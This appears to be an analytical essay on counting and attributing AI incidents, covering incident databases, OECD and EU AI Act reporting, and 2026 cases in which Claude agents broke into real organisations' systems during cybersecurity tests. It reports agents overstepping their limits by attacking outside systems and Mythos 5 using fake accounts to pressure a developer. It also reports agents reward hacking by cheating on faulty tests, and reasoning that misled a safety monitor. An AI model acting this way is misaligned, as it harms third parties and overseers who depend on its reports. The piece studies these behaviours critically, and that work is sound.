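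Successes are missing too. If a robotaxi brakes in time for a pedestrian whom another car has thrown into its lane, there is no harm to record. The event usually doesn't count as a near miss either, because the guide excludes events that a built-in safeguard contained. We therefore can't use such an archive to work out how often the software copes with the situation in which it once failed.

Coverage is also uneven. Atherton and McGregor expect English-language stories, prominent companies and spectacular events to be overrepresented. Incident databases almost anywhere in the world will record a robotaxi dragging a woman along a main street in San Francisco, but they may not record a warehouse robot breaking a worker's foot.

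### How consistent are the labels?

Cause labels are of little use for comparing incidents if two people reading the same reports choose different causes. CSET has two annotators classify each incident independently, followed by peer review and spot checks, so it must have the data to measure how often they agree, but its charts don't include that figure. Agreement may be high on whether a car was involved and low on whether the technology was clearly linked to the harm, and an overall percentage wouldn't show the difference.

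Language models now do much of the work of classifying incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository uses one to classify each incident from the database's reports, rate its severity and list possible causes. It cautions that the reports vary in quality and detail. Another version of the tracker shows a confidence level for the classification, but a model that processes four news stories about a settlement can assign high confidence to a conclusion that the engineering evidence would overturn.

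The most relevant test of consistency is Jang's 2026 study of the federal crash reports, in which irrelevant details and the companies' wording affected the language model's answers. Jang could check some of those answers against the contact fields on the federal form, but Incident 726 has no such fields. Jang's results also don't carry over directly to labels for cause, which could be more stable or less stable. To find out, someone would have to give several annotators and models the same incidents, preferably ones a safety board had already investigated, and compare their answers with the board's.

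News summaries can mislead both human and model annotators. Axios reported Exponent's finding that the Cruise car had accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian. That was true until shortly after the Nissan hit her. An annotator who read only that sentence from Axios might rule out a perception failure, but the car drove on partly because it had lost track of her.

### The OECD's common format

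The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has tried to get governments to record incidents in the same way. Its definition covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. In February 2025 it proposed a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The criteria cover the harm, the people affected, the economic setting, the data, the model and its task. The framework gives an investigator more context than the AI Incident Database's basic fields, but it is a format for describing incidents and doesn't supply a site's crash record or the miles a fleet has driven.

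The OECD also runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies news stories. One entry concerns an earlier event in San Francisco, when the fire department said that two stationary Cruise cars had delayed the care of an injured pedestrian, who died. The title of OECD's *Cruise Robotaxis Block Ambulance, Contributing to Pedestrian Death in San Francisco* (2023) presents the cars as one contributor, but the explanation underneath makes a different claim, classifying the event as an incident because the cars' failure "directly led to harm". The explanation omits who or what first injured the pedestrian and whether a faster ambulance would have saved them.

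CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends going further than a shared format by combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports and creating an agency to investigate AI incidents. The Cruise case supports both ideas. Reports from bystanders and firefighters could have exposed the gap in the company's account, and an agency with access to the vehicle's data would not have had to rely on a video call.

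### When the EU requires a report

Under the European Union's AI Act, the duty to report an incident depends partly on causation. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report any serious incident to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to a person's health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

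The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. This is a higher threshold than in the American order, which makes companies report a crash even if someone only alleges that their vehicle contributed. The provider has at most 15 days from learning of the incident, or 10 if someone has died, and may send an incomplete report first.

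The word "indirectly" matters most when a person acts between the system and the harm. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 gives the example of software that misreads a medical scan, leading a doctor who relies on the result to trethe patient wrongly. The software still indirectly causes the harm, even though the doctor chooses the treatment. By the same reasoning, a human mistake such as the Nissan driver's would not by itself excuse a provider from reporting an incident.

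The weak point is that the provider makes the first judgment about causation. A company that believed someone else's bad driving was to blame, as Cruise's executives did on the first night, might sincerely see no link to report. The Act offers some protection, but only once the provider has reported. The provider must then investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before informing the authorities.

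A crash like Cruise's would mostly fall outside Article 73, because the Act leaves road vehicles to the EU's separate vehicle approval rules. The duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules on which the duty depends. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament provisionally agreed to delay those rules until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for built-in AI.

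## AI agents in 2026: a faulty test environment or a faulty model?

Between July and September 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were working as agents, taking long series of actions without a human directing each step. They had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test environment had left them connected.

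This resembles a robotaxi crash at a badly built intersection, except that the agent was operating in a test environment that a contractor had built, not on a public road. Nobody knows how people would have behaved there.

In each test, the model had a *capture-the-flag* task, a standard exercise in which the player breaks into a practice machine to find hidden information. All four environments came from Irregular, a company that tests AI models. The prompts didn't say which systems were off limits. Anthropic's fullest account is *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September. It counts seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of work.

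| Model | How it described the outside systems | What stopped it when Anthropic replayed the run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation | A flat statement that the system was on the public internet |
| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet | A sentence inserted into its reasoning, stating that the target was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | A note from the operator forbidding access |
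| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Not replayed |

### From operational failure to misalignment

Anthropic at first mostly blamed the environment. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools.) The prompt had told the models that they were offline, so by this account they mistook real systems for parts of the test.

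A month later, Anthropic blamed both the test environment and the models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists a failure of operational security and two faults in the models. The September assessment calls the first fault *biased reasoning*, interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The second is *recklessness*, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also withdrew its July claims about what the models had believed, because it had based those claims on what the models wrote in their reasoning.

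The best evidence of biased reasoning is that Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet when shown its own evidence out of context, but mostly failed to do so when it had a task to finish. Separate copies of the model looked at the outputs from the run one at a time and judged that 79% probably came from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly read the evidence that way in only three cases, or about 1%.

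Anthropic then rewound the run to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Like the Waymo at the flooded road, it often continued after noticing the hazard. A direct statement that the system was on the public internet did stop it, though in 22% of replays it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

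Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had nearly the same name as the fictional target. In replays, it went on to access the company's site 69% of the time, and 67% of the time when a record showed that the business was years old. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, mostly just to read pages, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. One sentence from the operator would probably have prevented this attack, but a careful agent would have asked about permission without being prompted.

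The environment was more to blame in the Opus 4.6 incident. That model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness blocked the command. It tried to give up seven more times before the run ended. The internal research model might also have stopped if it had been given a way to quit. When researchers told it that it could quit a broken task without penalty, it quit in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone.

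### Operator error, model fault or both

Some outside commentators still think the operators were mainly at fault. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that the same problem at Irregular led to break-ins by models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. She sees this mainly as a failure to manage suppliers, and argues that a model that attacks systems while believing it is in an exercise is doing what the exercise requires. Irregular, as quoted by CyberScoop, said that internet access "was unintentionally made available" and that this led some models to attack real systems.

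Her argument fits the Opus 4.6 version, which kept trying to quit and mostly believed the outside systems were part of the exercise, though it briefly wondered whether they were unrelated. It is a poor fit for Opus 4.7, which knew it was handling real people's data.

The but-for test doesn't favour either explanation. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. The incidents also wouldn't have happened if the models had stopped when they saw evidence that the systems were real. Both problems are worth fixing, and Anthropic has started on both.

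Blaming the environment does not clear Anthropic either. The company ran models without their usual cyber safeguards and, by its own account, relied largely on the environment's configuration to contain them. Nobody verified that configuration, so this looks like a deployment fault as well. The prompt was also badly worded, because it contained a false statement about the environment and no instruction to stay off the internet. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access".

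A decision by Anthropic also contributed to the model's faults. Some of the company's early training tasks rewarded a model for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic left these tasks out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and now calls the omission a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained with more such tasks scored an average of 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for the released model.

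Whether the models' behaviour counts as a system fault depends, as before, on the standard used to judge it. The prompts set no limits on where to look for the flag, so the models broke no explicit rule about scope. Anthropic's July post suggests a human standard instead, arguing that a human participant who went to the lengths Mythos 5 did would probably have realised that this was no longer just a test. That guess about people seems right to me, but nobody appears to have tested it by putting human security experts in the same environment.

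### Other models in the same situation

Testers could help separate the causes by running the same model in a correctly built environment and different models in the faulty one.

The four companies' incidents resemble the second comparison, and they show that the problem wasn't peculiar to Claude. But we only hear about the models that attacked something. To judge the environment, we would also need to know how many models had the same unintended access and left outside systems alone.

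Anthropic made a more controlled comparison by replaying three of its runs with nine models. Each model took over just before the original model did something harmful. The table gives the approximate share of replays in which the new model did not go ahead with the harmful action on its next turn.

| Model taking over | Mythos 5's run | Research model's run | Opus 4.7's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 23% | 0% | 17% |
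| Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 48% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

The surroundings are the same within each column, so the differences come from the models. But no single driver factor could describe Opus 5, which always held back in one situation and almost never did in another.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the original models. Anthropic chose these moments because those models had misbehaved there, just as we looked at the Mountain View exit because a Tesla had crashed there. Each original model was also continuing its own train of thought, while the others inherited somebody else's. (A single run can mislead in the other direction too. In July, Anthropic took some comfort from the research model's decision to stop when it recognised a real company. When researchers replayed that moment, it stopped only 5.5% of the time.)

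To avoid these problems, Anthropic built a simulated version of the faulty test and ran each model through it from the start. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system, in 82% of 150 runs. The figure was 31% for Opus 5, 33% for Mythos 5.1, and between 12% and 39% across all seven other models tested. Such different results on the same faulty task are hard to explain if the environment was the only thing wrong.

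The absolute rates are less informative because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the models took severely harmful actions only after correctly describing some part of the simulated situation as fake.

Versions of the same model can behave differently because of their training. Anthropic simulated a separate incident, in which OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Opus 4.8 never carried out the attack, but a version that researchers had deliberately trained on tasks with exploitable grading did so in 38% of runs.

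### The same model with the environment repaired

A sealed environment would have prevented the harm, but it would not have shown whether Mythos 5 could be trusted. Sealing the environment removes the exposure without changing the driver factor, as did the weather limits that kept Waymo's cars away from floods. A more revealing test would deliberately give the model internet access and check whether it behaved well.

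Something close to this has happened. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own cybersecurity evaluation, and the model took several unauthorised actions there too. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), these included using fake accounts to pressure a real software developer. Accidental internet access can't explain that case, but other features shared by the two tests might. Anthropic had switched off the cyber safeguards for both, and it says such exercises select for persistence.

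Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about why newer models did better. Those models may have been trained better, or they may have been more aware of being evaluated. If awareness explains the improvement, the newer models might behave worse outside a test.

METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, found no evidence in an initial scan that agents had hacked third parties during its own evaluations. This is only weak evidence that Irregular's environments were at fault, since METR's tasks may have given agents much less reason to attack anything. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents. This matters because Anthropic has so far been judging its own models, though it judged them more harshly in September than in July.

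### An experiment that changes only the surroundings

A Harvard Business School study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), varies the agents' environment much more cleanly. *Reward hacking* means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents, and wrote down the design and analysis plan for each beforehand.

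Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. An agent could cheat, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that test's input. The instructions forbade cheating and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Unlike in Anthropic's incidents, the standard was explicit and the agents had a working alternative to cheating.

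Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could read their teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That 94% is for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which made up about 80% of all the agents in the study. It also seems to come from teams whose records real teammates had written, so chance alone didn't decide which agents saw a cheat. Some problems may be easier to cheat on, which would make both the teammate and the agent more likely to cheat. Vaid planted the cheats in later experiments, which removes this difficulty. The table shows the share of agents that cheated in one of those experiments.

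| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The model is the same within each row, so the record caused the increase. Smaller changes mattered too. When single agents read one extra sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record and no such sentence.

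Catching the cheats helped only partly. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. The agents may have learned how to cheat from the record, as well as taking it as permission.

Surroundings therefore had a very large effect, but the model also mattered a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted cheat in 84 cases, and every time it reported the faulty test and did not cheat. Under the same arithmetic as in the invented intersection, removing a single accepted cheat would prevent about 90% of the cheating by gpt-4.1. If the experiments are comparable, replacing the model with Opus 5.5 would prevent all of it. The shares again add up to far more than 100%, and a company could truthfully quote either one.

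Not all Claude models resist copying cheats. Vaid cites another study in which the older Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. All of Vaid's own tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, where cheating harms nobody directly, so an agent that cheats on them may still refuse to break into a company.

### What to divide the incidents by

Vaid could calculate rates because every task offered an opportunity to cheat and somebody recorded what each agent did. For most incidents outside experiments, there is no count of opportunities and no human baseline.

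Nobody seems to record how often human security testers attack the wrong company, the way police record crashes, and many such mistakes are probably settled in private. These agents also work differently from people, since they can run the same exercise thousands of times or continue for 34 hours. Researchers could give human experts a replica of the faulty test, but the experts might suspect that it was staged, as the models did.

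Even without a human baseline, a rate would be useful for comparing models or tracking one company over time, but it depends heavily on which runs are counted. In July, Anthropic had found six offending runs among 141,006 in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access, or about one in 23,500. After the wider search, it had found seven among roughly 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. The apparent rate fell by a factor of nearly 3,000, mostly because the wider search included a huge number of transcripts in which nothing similar could have happened. In the simulated test, where every run gave Mythos 5 a reason to overstep, the rate was 82%.

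There are at least three candidates for a better denominator:

- **Tasks** are easy to count, but one task may take a minute and another may take a day.
- **Hours of work** allow for length, though an hour spent summarising documents carries much less risk than an hour of attacking practice machines.
- **Opportunities to overstep** are moments when an agent could get ahead by doing something it isn't allowed to do, such as when its task is impossible but an outside system is within reach.

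Opportunities to overstep are the closest equivalent of entries into a dangerous intersection. If two companies' agents each complete a million tasks and overstep 10 times, their rates per task are identical. But if the first company's agents had 10,000 opportunities and the second's had 20, the first company's agents overstepped in 0.1% of their opportunities and the second's in 50%.

The drawback is that somebody has to define what counts as an opportunity and record the cases where the agent behaved well. Companies could begin with situations they already know cause trouble, such as broken tasks and unexpected internet access. Anthropic has built a monitor that blocks an agent when it aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gets online, so the company may already have some of the data.

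No leading AI company appears to publish a running count of its agents' tasks, hours or opportunities alongside its incidents, as Waymo does with miles. The closest figure in Anthropic's assessment covers training, not customer use. In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often deployment produces the conditions that provoked the worst behaviour in its simulated test.

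The number of incidents is uncertain too. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed the intrusions, and the company's first search missed the Opus 4.6 incident. The agent's account can also mislead automated searches, much as the wording of crash reports misled Jang's language model. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which described everything as simulated, and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. A company that searched its transcripts less thoroughly, or accepted its models' explanations without checking them, would report fewer incidents and look safer than Anthropic.
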